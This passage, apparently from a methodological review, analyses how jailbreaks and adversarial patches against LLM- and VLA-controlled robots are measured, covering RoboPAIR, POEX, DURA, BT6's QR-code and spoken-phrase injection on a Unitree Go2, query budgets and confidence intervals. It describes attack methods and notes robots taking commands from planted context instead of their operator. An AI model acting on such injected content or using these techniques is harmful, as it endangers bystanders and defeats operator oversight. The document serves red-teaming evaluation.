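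The physical tests used two robot arms, a UR3e from Universal Robots and a myCobot 280-Pi from Elephant Robotics, connected to a microphone with speech recognition, a depth camera and GPT-4-turbo as the planner. Five requests from each of the seven categories gave 35 evaluations per attack. The arm carried out the malicious command in 68.57% of evaluations on average, equivalent to 24 out of 35. Direct requests succeeded in 22.85% of evaluations, or 8 out of 35.

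Zhang, Zhu and colleagues note that the attacks were slightly less effective in the physical tests than in the digital ones. The three attacks on GPT-4-turbo averaged about 71% in the digital tests, so the difference is roughly one evaluation in 35. This comparison can't isolate the effect of speech recognition, because the physical tests used only 35 of the 277 requests and added a camera and an arm as well as a microphone. To measure the effect of voice, the team would have had to type the same 35 requests into the same system and compare the results.

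The arms are commercial products, but the team built the software that connected them to GPT-4-turbo. The rates therefore apply to that prototype, whereas the Go2 results concern a voice assistant that Unitree ships to customers. The team also wrote the prototype's system prompt and describes the role-playing instructions as designed to fit that prompt. An attacker who had not seen the prompt might well guess that it tells the robot to act as a helpful robot assistant, and the attack may need no more than that. The tests do not establish how well such a guess would work, because the team already knew the prompt when it wrote the attack.

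The paper's two descriptions of the attacker are hard to reconcile. The experiments assume an ordinary user who speaks to the robot, but according to the ethics statement, the attacks need "expert-level physical access". The statement also lists other requirements, including a robot without basic safety monitoring and surroundings that make the harm possible, such as a weapon within the arm's reach. These may matter more than the attacker's expertise to someone assessing a real installation, because an arm with nothing dangerous nearby cannot do most of what the malicious requests describe, even if it tries to comply.

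### Other languages and other sensors

The Go2 prompts that Robey and colleagues print and the BadRobot examples are all in English. Huang, Li and colleagues found in December 2025 that the Go2 rejected inappropriate prompts in English but answered equivalent prompts in Chinese with role-play, insults and unsafe dialogue. They suggest that the two languages pass through different filters or fallback models. Someone who speaks both languages could find such a gap in two attempts, without a system prompt or a computer.

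They report this as an observation, without a number of prompts or a success rate, and they demonstrate speech but not movement. They argue that the same weakness could lead to unsafe actions where dialogue controls the robot, which is plausible but untested in their work. The finding matters mainly for direct requests, which succeeded in only 3 of 35 trials on the Go2 in the experiments of Robey and colleagues. Using another language could raise that rate considerably, whereas RoboPAIR's was already 100%. Testers should therefore state the language they spoke, as it can change both how the recogniser transcribes the speech and what the model refuses.

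In August 2026 the group BT6 demonstrated a different kind of attack on a Go2 at Black Hat USA, a security conference. A Russian-language news report by Antipov (2026), *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, gives some of the conditions. BT6 used the Google models Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and influenced the robot only through its standard camera and microphone, without breaking into its controller, stealing credentials or altering its firmware. In one experiment, phrases spoken near the robot became part of the model's context and could lead it to choose more aggressive behaviour. In another, the robot's camera read a QR code with an instruction to run up to a particular person and jump.

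This requires less access at delivery than the 2024 experiment did. The attacker needs to be within earshot or to place an image in the camera's view, but does not need a phone connected to the robot. BT6 also describe cases in which the robot took commands from the planted context instead of the operator, or ignored or delayed later orders because of it. An operator who saw the robot misbehave might then be unable to stop it by voice.

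Antipov's report has much less detail about the search. BT6 compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the spoken signal, which is evidence that the signal made a difference. But the report does not include how many phrases they tried, how many runs they did or what share succeeded. It is also unclear from the report who wrote the system prompt for the Gemini models and whether BT6 rehearsed on a copy. BT6 had analysed the Go2's firmware and found a function for attacking people, so they knew far more about the robot than a passer-by would. Anyone who wants to calculate a success rate would need the missing details from BT6's slides, which Antipov links to.

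The demonstration does not update the success rates for BenBen either, because it used the same robot with a different language model. For a robot that runs Google's model, an attacker could easily meet one condition of an offline search, which is access to the model that controls the robot. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* announces that developers can use the model through a public API, so the attacker would not have to guess the version. Results can also go out of date quickly. According to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, the company deprecated version 1.6 on August 31, less than three weeks after Antipov's report, and told developers to move to version 2.

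Researchers can also count attempts when they attack a robot through its sensors. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) studied prompt injection through several sensory channels on a robot built with ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. He made 100 independent runs of each version of the attack on five language models from four model families. With 100 runs, a measured success rate would rarely differ from the true rate by more than about ten percentage points by chance. If only a single success is reported and the number of attempts is unknown, the attack might work nearly every time or might have worked once in a hundred tries.

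## Testing what access changes when the target stays the same

The three systems that Robey and colleagues attacked differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of access. Other researchers have changed only the attacker's access, keeping the target, goals and success criteria the same.

The most thorough tests of this kind attack VLAs through images. A small image patch in the camera's view makes the robot fail at an ordinary task, such as picking up a cup. These tests show how much an attacker gains from gradients, queries, or knowing which public model a robot is built on. The attacks are related to spoken jailbreaks, but their failure rates are not jailbreak rates, because the robot has no harmful request to refuse and a failed task doesn't necessarily harm anyone.

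*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) provides a smaller example with text. It describes RoboGuard, a safety filter for LLM-controlled robots, and tests it by running the RoboPAIR attack on the same guarded robot with different levels of access. The attack succeeded 2.5% of the time when it had only the filter's inputs and outputs, 2.9% with the robot's world model (its record of its surroundings), 3.8% with the filter's internal specifications, and 5.2% with the states of both the filter and the world model. The rate doubled from the least access to the most, although neighbouring rates differ by about as much as their margins of error. RoboPAIR doesn't use gradients, so even the white-box version measures how much leaked information helps an attacker, not how much the weights would help.

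### DURA with and without gradients

*Hidden in Plain Sight* presents DURA, an attack that designs a natural-looking patch to push a robot towards an action the attacker chooses, such as freezing. The main target is OpenVLA, a VLA with public weights, running in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of robot tasks. DURA starts from a harmless picture and uses an image generator to alter it step by step, so that the robot's actions move closer to the chosen one. When the model's gradients are available, DURA uses them to calculate each change. Otherwise, it tries many random variations at each step, gets the model's predicted actions for each, and combines the variations according to how well they did.

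The team also ran an earlier attack, TMA, with and without access to gradients. In the version without access, they used a standard method to estimate the gradients from queries. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot failed its task, averaged over the four suites.

| Condition | Simulated setting | Physical setting |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Harmless patch | 39.5% | 39.5% |
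| DURA, with gradients | 100% | 100% |
| DURA, action outputs only | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| TMA, with gradients | 99.8% | 86.6% |
| TMA, gradients estimated from queries | 42.3% | 39.3% |

All these runs took place in the simulator, so "physical" is a misleading name. In the simulated setting, the team designed the patches on an OpenVLA model trained on LIBERO. In the physical setting, they designed them on an OpenVLA model trained on recordings of real robots, then tested them on the LIBERO models. The attacker in the physical setting therefore had access to a model related to the target, which probably explains why TMA lost 13 points there even with gradients. The team separately held a printed patch in front of a real Franka robot arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped while the patch was in view and resumed when it was gone, but they give no success rate.

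Without gradients, DURA dropped 14 points in the simulated setting and TMA dropped 57.5. The target, the tasks and the number of queries were the same for both attacks, so how much gradients help against OpenVLA depends on how well the attack works without them.

### Failures that would have happened anyway

The attack success rate in this experiment counts every failed run, including those the robot would have failed without an attack. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its runs with no patch in view. A harmless patch raised that to 39.5%, presumably because it covers part of the scene or looks unfamiliar.

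Read alone, TMA's 42.3% without gradients overstates the attack's effect, because the rate for a harmless patch is only 2.8 points lower. In the physical setting, TMA's rate is slightly below the harmless patch's. The queries gave the attacker almost no advantage over using an ordinary picture.

Without gradients, DURA's failure rate of 86.0% in the simulated setting is 46.5 points above the rate with a harmless patch. No attack could add more than 60.5 points, so DURA achieved about three quarters of the possible effect in that setting, and about two thirds in the physical one. The effect also varied widely between suites. On the Spatial suite, failures in the simulated setting rose from 27% with a harmless patch to 100%. On the Long suite, where the robot already failed 67% of its runs with a harmless patch, they rose to 80%.

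The right baseline depends on the question. For an owner who wants to know how easily someone could disrupt the robot, the baseline is no patch, since even a harmless picture disrupts it. Comparing with the harmless patch instead measures what the attacker's knowledge contributed. In a jailbreak test, the direct request is a similar baseline because it gives the attacker's success rate without any special method.

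Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do not settle this second comparison in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*. In simulation, they placed a small sphere with a specially designed texture in the workspace of two VLAs, and success rates fell by an average of 31.2 to 39.9 points. They compared these results with runs that had no added object, so some of the drop may come from the sphere's presence rather than its texture.

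Failure rates also don't measure how much control the attacker gains. DURA measured the share of the robot's steps that matched the attacker's chosen action. That share was 25.0% with no patch, 67.3% with a patch made from action outputs alone, and 82.0% with a patch made from gradients.

### What the missing gradients cost in queries

Without gradients, DURA updates its patch 100 times with 2,048 queries per update, or 204,800 queries per patch. TMA had the same query budget. DURA's patch works on many tasks, so an attacker needs to make these queries only once, not for every run.

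The number of model inputs may be even higher. DURA pastes each candidate patch into a batch of camera pictures to evaluate it. If the paper counts each candidate as one query and the batch holds 16 pictures, as in the team's timing tests, the model processed almost 3.3 million inputs.

With 128 queries per update, or 12,800 in all, the failure rate was 49%. In the same series of tests, it reached 100% at the full query budget. That matches the main result for the Spatial suite but not the 86.0% average across suites, and the paper does not say whether the series used only the Spatial suite.

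This search would take too long on a physical robot. Showing it 204,800 printed patches for ten seconds each would take almost 24 days without a break. The attacker needs either a software interface that accepts pictures and returns actions, or a copy of the model. Anyone with a copy of OpenVLA also has its weights, and so would have no reason to do without gradients. The black-box condition is therefore realistic mainly for models whose makers let others send inputs but keep the weights private.

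A third possibility is to design the attack without querying the target. Developers build most VLAs by training a public image-and-text model further on robot data. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed patches using only that public model. OpenVLA succeeded in 68.75% of LIBERO runs with no patch, about 48% to 49% with a meaningless patch, and 33.2% with the strongest patch they designed using pictures of LIBERO tasks.

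They also changed what the attacker knew while keeping OpenVLA as the target. The most effective patches designed on a model that shares only part of OpenVLA's ancestry still let the robot succeed in 43.78% of runs, and patches from a more distant model did no better than random noise. Knowing the right ancestor therefore lowered the robot's success rate by about another 15 percentage points. Knowing the robot's tasks made no measurable difference, because patches designed with pictures from a different set of tasks worked just as well (32.9%).

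These results do not carry over to every VLA. The developers of π0.5 retrained much of the ancestor, and the robot running it still succeeded in more than 92% of runs with any of the team's patches, compared with about 94% with a meaningless patch. The 33.2% also can't be compared directly with DURA's results to show the effect of access, because the two teams used different attack methods and recorded different failure rates for OpenVLA without a patch.

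### Attacks through the instruction

An attacker can also make a VLA fail by changing the words it receives. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) credits Jones and colleagues (2025) with the first such attack on VLAs. The attack adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a chatbot jailbreak that uses gradients to choose words step by step. According to Pang and colleagues, it appends a short text to the instruction and needs the target's parameters. Jones and colleagues later extended it to targets whose weights they could not read by finding the text on one model and using it on another. The attacker therefore needs white-box access to a model to find the text, but an outsider could type the finished text.

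*SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses no gradients from the target. It trains a language model to edit instructions, rewarding the model when the robot does worse in simulation. For each instruction, the model can change at most 200 characters and call its editing tools at most four times. The edits reduced average task success across six VLAs from 93.9% to 73.3%.

Wu and colleagues subtract the failures that would have happened anyway and report the difference, 20.6 percentage points, as the attack success rate. DURA's rate includes those failures. Their attack scores 26.7% by DURA's definition, and DURA without gradients scores 62.5 by theirs in the simulated setting. Comparing 20.6 with DURA's 86.0 would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two attacks.

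The edit budget limits how conspicuous the attack is, not how often the attacker can query a robot. The attacker practised against π0.5 on 28 tasks before being tested on 12 others, and the practice runs do not count towards the 200 edits. This practice seems to have added little to the drop in task success. GPT-5 mini, with the same editing tools but no such training, reduced task success by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained attacker. However, the trained attacker needed fewer than half as many character edits. Because the two attackers are different language models, the comparison does not isolate the value of practising on the target.

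For jailbreaks proper, *POEX* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a matched test. The paper tested 150 harmful instructions, such as breaking a vase, on language models acting as planners for a robot arm. The models' system prompt contained safety rules. The attack, also called POEX, uses gradients to find a short string of English words to add to each instruction. An attempt succeeded if the model wrote a harmful plan that the robot could execute.

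The table compares POEX with asking directly and with three other methods on the same models. TAP is an automated chatbot attack that repeatedly rewrites a request and keeps the promising versions. The BadRobot row gives the result of the best of the three BadRobot attacks on each model.

| Method | What it uses | Llama-3-8B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The request alone | 2.67% | 31.33% | 44.00% |
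| TAP | Queries and answers | 6.67% | 13.33% | 33.33% |
| BadRobot | No gradients | 10.67% | 40.67% | 44.00% |
| GCG | Gradients | 16.67% | 54.67% | 54.67% |
| POEX | Gradients | 24.00% | 82.67% | 74.67% |

The attacks that use gradients did best on all three models, so white-box access probably helped a lot here. How much it helped is uncertain because the rows differ in method as well as access. GCG and POEX both use gradients, but they are 28 points apart on Ministral.

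POEX also worked on models whose weights the team could not read. On GPT-4-Turbo, direct requests succeeded 8.67% of the time. Adding words found on Llama raised the success rate to 29.14%, while words found on Ministral raised it to 38.67% and words found on Qwen to 46.00%. At least one of the three versions worked for 52.66% of instructions, but that figure allows three attempts per instruction where the others allow one.

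The team then spoke six of the instructions, with their added words, to two real robots that used GPT-4-Turbo. Restricting the search to English words helped the speech recogniser transcribe them. With ten trials per instruction, a Franka arm carried out the harmful action in 33 of 60 trials and a Unitree G1 humanoid in 43 of 60. Most failures were mechanical, such as a gripper that did not grasp the object. As in the Go2 experiment, searching for the added words required access that was not needed to deliver them.

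### Is a white-box rate an upper bound?

An outsider might succeed more often than an attacker who can read the whole system, so a white-box rate of, say, 60% is not necessarily a limit on what others could achieve.

This is correct for the best possible attack, because an attacker with full access can ignore the extra information and do what an outsider would do. Let V(A) be the highest success rate any attack could reach with access A when the target, goals, standard of success, and limits on queries and computation are fixed. If white-box access W includes everything in black-box access B, then V(W) ≥ V(B).

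But an experiment measures the rate r of the attack that the researchers ran, not V(W), and we know only that r ≤ V(W). The outsider's best rate, V(B), is also at most V(W), so r could be above or below V(B).

An attack with less access can also outperform one with more. *Hidden in Plain Sight* repeats its comparison on a second VLA, π0-FAST, where TMA made the robot fail 58.0% of its runs with full use of gradients, while DURA made it fail every run using only action outputs. TMA's 58.0% was therefore not an upper limit for attackers without gradients. DURA with gradients also scored 100% on π0-FAST, so V(W) is at least as high as V(B), but TMA's result alone would not have shown this. Suya and colleagues found a similar reversal in experiments on image classifiers.

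An attack method can also succeed less often than a direct request. In tests on Qwen by Lu and colleagues, TAP succeeded for 33.33% of the instructions and the direct request for 44.00%. They suggest that TAP's role-playing prompts conflict with the robot's system prompt, and that TAP's judge, built for chatbots, steers the search in the wrong direction. An attacker who can run TAP can also make the direct request, so 33.33% is too low even as an estimate of what black-box access allows.

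Better methods can change these figures substantially even when access stays the same. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) reports an average failure rate of 63.68% across 12 VLAs for patches designed on other models, compared with roughly 18% to 21% for the earlier methods in its comparison.

Even the theoretical guarantee holds only when the target stays the same. The words that POEX found on Llama succeeded 24.00% of the time on Llama, with white-box access, and between 27% and 31% of the time on three closed models. A white-box success rate for typed instructions also puts no upper bound on the success rate of an attacker who can show the camera a picture, unless the white-box attacker could do that too.

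Testers can make a white-box figure more useful by also running every weaker attack they know of, starting with the direct request. If they count a goal as achieved when any of the attacks works, the combined rate will be at least as high as the rate for any single attack. An untried attack could still succeed more often, and the combined rate comes from more attempts per goal than any single attack had.

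### Why test with full access anyway?

Few attackers can inspect a whole system, so a high white-box success rate can overstate the danger from a passer-by. A robot's maker still has two good reasons to run the white-box test.

Information meant to stay secret can leak. The Go2 recited its system prompt, and the model a VLA is built from is often public from the start. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) found that an attacker with modest resources can closely approximate a chatbot filter's hidden rules by querying it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a system for checking robots' plans, argues for white-box tests because the system's security "should not depend on hiding the verification algorithm".

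Keeping the ancestor model secret can still help for a time. Pang and colleagues' patches lost their effect when they came from the wrong ancestor, so a maker who concealed the right one would have gained some protection. But if the ancestor's name leaks, the maker can't easily replace it in robots already on sale.

The other reason is that weak attacks make a defence look better than it is. A maker who tested OpenVLA only with TMA and estimated gradients would have seen failure rates close to those for a harmless patch, and might have concluded that an attacker without the weights was no threat. DURA, with the same access and the same number of queries, made the robot fail in 86.0% of runs. A test with true gradients would have exposed the weakness, since TMA reached a 99.8% failure rate with them.

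A low attack success rate is stronger evidence for a defense when the attacker had more access. RoboGuard's 2.5% rate against an attacker who saw only its inputs and outputs could have depended on keeping its rules secret. The 5.2% rate against an attacker who could read its internal state is higher, but it is better evidence for the filter because it would still apply if the rules leaked. That result covers only RoboPAIR, and an attack that used gradients might succeed more often.

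## Counting goals, trials and queries

Two testers can have the same access to the same robot and still publish rates that nobody can compare, because one counts harmful actions and the other counts attempts. To make a result comparable, a tester needs to report five things:

- Goals. How many harmful actions did the attacker try to bring about, and did the tester leave any out? Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, made small changes to a VLA's instruction so that the robot carried out a different task of the attacker's choosing. They kept only the cases in which the robot could do both tasks when asked plainly. The attack on OpenVLA succeeded in 91.8% of those, which is at most about 64% of the cases they started with.
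- Trials per goal. How many times did the tester run the whole attack on each goal, and how did the trials combine into a rate? *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* (2026), a study of chatbots that accept images, has five trials per request and counts a request as a success if any of the five works. Robey's team also ran five trials per action but counted each one separately.
- Target queries per trial. How many inputs did the target receive, including the ones it refused? Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend keeping failed calls and retries in the record as well.
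- Auxiliary model calls. How often did the attack call other models, for example to write prompts or judge answers? Nguyen and colleagues advise counting each kind of call separately.
- Stopping and selection. Did the attack stop at its first success, or did the tester choose the best result at the end? The number of separate searches matters too. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, an attack that rewrites requests achieved 64% of goals with five searches of up to five rounds each, and 16% with a single search of up to five rounds.

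### When one command is more than one query

The in-context jailbreak takes two queries per trial, because the refused request counts as a query. Leaving it out would omit the exchange that makes the result a jailbreak. Dolphins is a borderline case because it obeyed the direct request to ignore a stop sign every time. Robey and colleagues report five successes for the in-context jailbreak on that action but do not explain what they did when there was no refusal to follow up.

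A single command can also trigger several calls to the robot's language model. In the weapon search that Robey and colleagues report for the Jackal, the planner sends the robot to a shelf, receives an update on what the robot found there, and writes a second reply. The attacker's one query to the robot led its software to call GPT-4o twice.

The difference is much larger for a VLA, which processes the same instruction repeatedly as the robot moves. *Reflex* (2026), a paper on running such models faster, estimates that a movement of T steps takes about T/h calls if the robot carries out h control steps per call. A robot that runs at 30 steps per second and carries out ten steps per call would make about 60 calls in 20 seconds, all from one instruction.

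Puthumanaillam and colleagues count every one of those calls as a query. If a model combines several samples to produce each movement, they count each sample. One of their VLAs uses eight samples per movement, which would turn the 60 queries into 480. They do not count the internal steps a model takes to refine a single sample.

A tester can count either commands or model calls, provided they say whether the target is the robot or the model inside it. A limit of 100 commands is very different from a limit of 100 model calls. The number of commands matters to a guard watching a visitor talk to the robot, and the number of model calls matters to whoever pays for them.

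### Work that serves many goals

Some of an attacker's work is useful for more than one goal. Once Robey's team had the Go2's system prompt, they could use it for all seven harmful actions. Suppose extracting it had taken 20 requests (they do not give the number). That averages about three requests per action, but an attacker who wanted only one of the actions would still have to make all 20. A tester should therefore report the shared requests separately and list the goals they served. Readers can then add them to the total for whichever goals concern them.

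Templates raise the same problem. The template Robey and colleagues used on the Go2 takes one query per trial, but they adapted it from a YouTube video, and nobody has reported how many attempts its inventor needed. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) describes a library of 16 reusable chatbot attacks. For each request, a planner tries up to ten of them and stops at the first success. That limit does not include the work of writing the library.

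An attack can also do nearly all of its work without querying the target. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) describes Blindfold, an attack that prepares its commands with a language model on the attacker's own computer and then sends the target a single input. Its target-query count is one per goal, however long the preparation takes.

### Averages that leave out the failures

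Testers who publish an average number of queries have to decide how to count failed attempts. Suppose an attacker tries ten goals with a budget of ten queries each. The attacker achieves five goals with two queries each and fails at the other five after using all ten queries on each, making 60 queries in total.

- Puthumanaillam and colleagues' "queries per success" covers only the successful cases, and would be 2.
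- *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses "average total attempts", which charges each failure the full budget, and would give 6.
- Dividing all the queries by the number of successes gives 12, which is what the attacker actually spent for each goal achieved.

Averaging the number of queries over successes alone can make a poor attack look efficient, because an attack that works only on the easiest goals usually needs few queries to achieve them.

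Papers also differ in which calls they count. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) counts calls to the target and to the model that writes the prompts, but not calls to the judges. By that convention, a RoboPAIR trial that ran for all ten rounds would count as 20 queries. Including calls to the judge and the syntax checker would raise the total to 40, while counting only calls to the target would lower it to 10.

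### The RoboPAIR query account

Robey and colleagues do not report how many queries RoboPAIR used, but their settings limit it to 350 target queries per robot. Each robot had 35 trials of at most ten rounds, with one prompt to the target per round. Each round also calls the attacker model, the judge and the syntax checker once, which adds at most 1,050 auxiliary calls per robot.

This assumes that every trial had its own search. The team describes "five independent trials" for each action, which could mean five searches or five deliveries of the same prompt, and doesn't specify which in the main text or appendices. The paper includes three different RoboPAIR prompts for the Go2's bomb-delivery action, which suggests more than one search. But the team ran the Go2 searches with two versions of GPT, and some of the prompts may come from runs outside the reported trials. The table shows how much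 difference this makes.

| Maximum per robot | One search per trial | One search per action |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 35 | 7 |
| Target queries during the search | 350 | 70 |
| Attacker, judge and checker calls | 1,050 | 210 |

With one search per action, delivering each prompt five times could add another 35 target queries.

The figures also need adjusting for each system. On the Go2, the search queries went to the stand-in, and using two GPT versions doubles the maximum to 700 queries and 2,100 auxiliary calls. The robot itself received 35 prompts from each version, plus the requests for its system prompt. On Dolphins, the first prompt usually worked, so the target probably received far fewer than 350 queries. The appendices give syntax checker instructions only for the Jackal and the Go2. If Dolphins had no checker, its maximum falls to 700 auxiliary calls.

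Robey and colleagues do not explain how they combined the judge's and syntax checker's scores to pick the best prompt when none met both thresholds. The method could matter because the syntax checker is instructed to give the full ten points to an answer that contains no code, even a refusal.

Choosing the best of many answers can also inflate a success rate. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if an attacker has 50 independent chances per goal and every answer fails, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed answers would still count 39.5% of goals as achieved. RoboPAIR's results on the physical robots are less exposed to this error because the robot had to carry out the action and two people checked the jailbreaks. A mistaken score of ten would more likely have lowered the success rate by ending a search too early.

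In its announcement, Penn Engineering gave a duration instead of a count, reporting that RoboPAIR needed "just days" to reach 100% on the three systems. That duration is compatible with either column of the table.

The next table sets RoboPAIR's maximum beside the other methods. The success rates are the lowest and highest across the three systems.

| Method | Target queries per trial | Target queries per robot | Auxiliary calls per robot | Success rate |
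|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1 | 35 | 0 | 3–14% |
| Template jailbreak | 1 | 35 | 0 | 86–94% |
| In-context jailbreak | 2 | 70 | 0 | 91–100% |
| PAIR | up to 10 | up to 350 | up to 700 | 14–49% |
| RoboPAIR | up to 10 | up to 350 | up to 1,050 | 100% |

On the Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded three more times than the in-context jailbreak but sent up to 280 more queries to the target. The comparison somewhat favors attacks with fixed wording, since the table leaves out the human effort of devising them.

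### What 35 successes out of 35 can support

An attack that succeeds in every trial may still fail sometimes. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The common textbook formula is useless here because it estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results. With no failures there is no variation, so the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against using this type of formula for small samples.

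The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, starts from the probability of the observed result. If an attack has a true success rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. The lower limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5%, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for each end. Solving pⁿ = 0.025 gives

p = 0.025^(1/n).

For 35 successes out of 35, the lower confidence limit on the success rate is 90%. An attack that worked 90% of the time would succeed 35 times out of 35 in about one experiment in 40, and a less reliable attack would do so less often. The limit is 48% for 5 out of 5 and 59% for 7 out of 7.

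Reports should name the method they use to calculate confidence limits, because different methods give slightly different results. For 10 successes out of 10, the exact method gives a lower limit of 69%, while the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses, gives 72%. A tester who wants only a lower limit may put the whole 5% error allowance at that end, which raises the limit for 35 out of 35 to 92%.

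All three exact limits can apply to RoboPAIR's results on one robot, because they answer different questions.

| Question | Evidence | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the attack work on one particular action? | 5 of 5 trials | 48% |
| How often does it work on average across these seven actions? | 35 of 35 trials | 90% |
| On what share of similar harmful actions does it work? | 7 of 7 actions | 59% |

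The 90% limit holds even if some of the seven actions are harder than others, because uneven rates make an unbroken run less likely than equal rates with the same average. But the limit requires independent trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the exact method to learned controllers, meets this condition by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for every run. The condition is harder to meet on a physical robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously.

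It is unclear whether RoboPAIR's five trials on an action were five deliveries of one prompt. If they were, they show how reliably that prompt works, but they are much weaker evidence of how reliably RoboPAIR finds one, because there was only one search per action. For one success in one attempt, the lower limit of the exact 95% confidence interval is 2.5%.

### Why more trials do not replace more goals

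Pooling trials from different actions can make a jailbreak look more general than it is. The template jailbreak on the Jackal succeeded in all 25 trials on the first five actions in the team's list, but failed in all five trials on the next action, covert surveillance. Treating the first 25 trials as independent gives a lower limit of 86% on the success rate, which might suggest that the attack would work on nearly any action.

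Those five trials were its only failures. If the failures had fallen at random among the 35 trials, the chance of all five landing on one action would have been about 1 in 46,000. Whether this attack worked evidently depended on the action, and the four trials after the first on each action added almost no information.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains the same problem for chatbots, where answers to one prompt share its difficulty and topic, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Robot trials on one goal also share the functions the robot needs and the objects around it. Asking a robot to block an exit a thousand times would measure the rate for that goal very precisely but leave the rate for covert surveillance unknown.

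Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives it as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of trials per goal and ρ measures how alike the results on one goal are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With five trials per goal, 35 trials are equivalent to 35 independent trials if ρ is 0, about 12 if ρ is 0.5, and 7 if ρ is 1.

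For the template jailbreak on the Jackal, ρ is 1 because all trials of the same action gave the same result. The pooled interval for 30 out of 35 trials is 70% to 95%, while the interval for 6 out of 7 actions is 42% to nearly 100%. The wider interval is the appropriate one for harmful actions outside the list.

RoboPAIR's perfect scores give no way to estimate ρ, because the results did not vary within or between actions. Treating the seven actions as the independent units is the cautious choice and gives the 59% limit. Clustered standard errors, described in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), are a more refined correction, but *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for them, and RoboPAIR has only seven actions.

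Robotics studies often pool trials from different tasks. *VoLo* (2026), a study of robots handling objects, reports an interval based on 42 trials per system, three on each of 14 tasks. That interval is reasonable for performance on those 14 tasks if repeated trials are independent, but it is probably too narrow for performance on tasks in general.

A tester limited to a few dozen trials will learn more about harmful actions in general by testing more actions than by repeating a few. The physical test of Blindfold used 20 different malicious instructions on a robot arm. Eighteen got past the safeguards (exact interval 68% to 99%), and the arm completed 12 (36% to 81%). If all 20 had succeeded, the lower limit would have been 83%, compared with 59% if all seven of seven actions had succeeded, and the test used 15 fewer trials than Robey and colleagues ran.

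These limits extend to other actions only if the tested ones are typical of them, and both teams chose their actions by hand. Testing each action once also cannot distinguish an action that always works from one that works half the time. Puthumanaillam and colleagues repeated each task in their physical experiments, running 15 trials on each of 20 tasks, or 300 trials for each condition they tested on a model.

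## Measuring success against the query budget

A tester who records every query can show how success grows with the number of queries instead of giving a single percentage. ASR@B is the share of goals that the attacker achieves within B target queries. An attack with an ASR@1 of 20% can have an ASR@100 of 90%, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless B is also reported.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to chatbot jailbreaks and reports it alongside the average number of target calls, the paper's term for queries. In that average, a goal the attacker achieves on the fourth call counts as 4, and one the attacker never achieves counts as the whole budget. Any warm-up calls to the target count too.

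### Drawing the curve

Suppose an attacker tries ten goals with a budget of ten queries each and moves to the next goal after the first success. The attacker achieves two goals on the first query, one each on the second, fourth and seventh, and none of the remaining five.

| Query budget B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| ASR@B | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

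The tester can plot the whole curve of ASR@B against B from one run at the largest budget, and the curve can only rise or stay level. The average number of queries is (1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 5 × 10)/10 = 6.5. This equals the area above the curve because the attacker sends each further query only for the goals still unachieved. Two attacks with the same ASR@10 can have very different averages if one succeeds earlier.

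A tester who keeps going after a success can use the extra attempts to get a smoother curve. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts on every goal and calculated how often a random selection of them would include a success. If k of M attempts succeeded, a random selection of N includes at least one success with probability

1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from M. With two successes in ten attempts, a selection of five includes a success 78% of the time. Averaging over the goals gives ASR@N. The method ignores the order of the attempts, so it does not suit attacks that learn from earlier answers.

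RoboPAIR can return a prompt that did not meet its thresholds. To measure its success at three queries, for example, a tester would have to take the best prompt after three rounds and try it on the robot. Counting only the searches that had stopped by then would miss some successes.

### Repeated attempts with a fixed chance of success

The simplest model of such a curve gives every attempt on a goal the same chance of success, p, and treats the attempts as independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so B attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^B. The chance of at least one success is therefore

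1 − (1 − p)^B.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt (p = 1%). The attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and about a 98% chance in 400, although later attempts are no more likely to work than the first.

The formula applies to one goal at a time. Using it with the average p for a list of goals overstates success whenever some goals are harder than others. The table compares two robots, both with an average p of 5%.

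| Query budget | Every goal has p = 5% | Half have p = 10%, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
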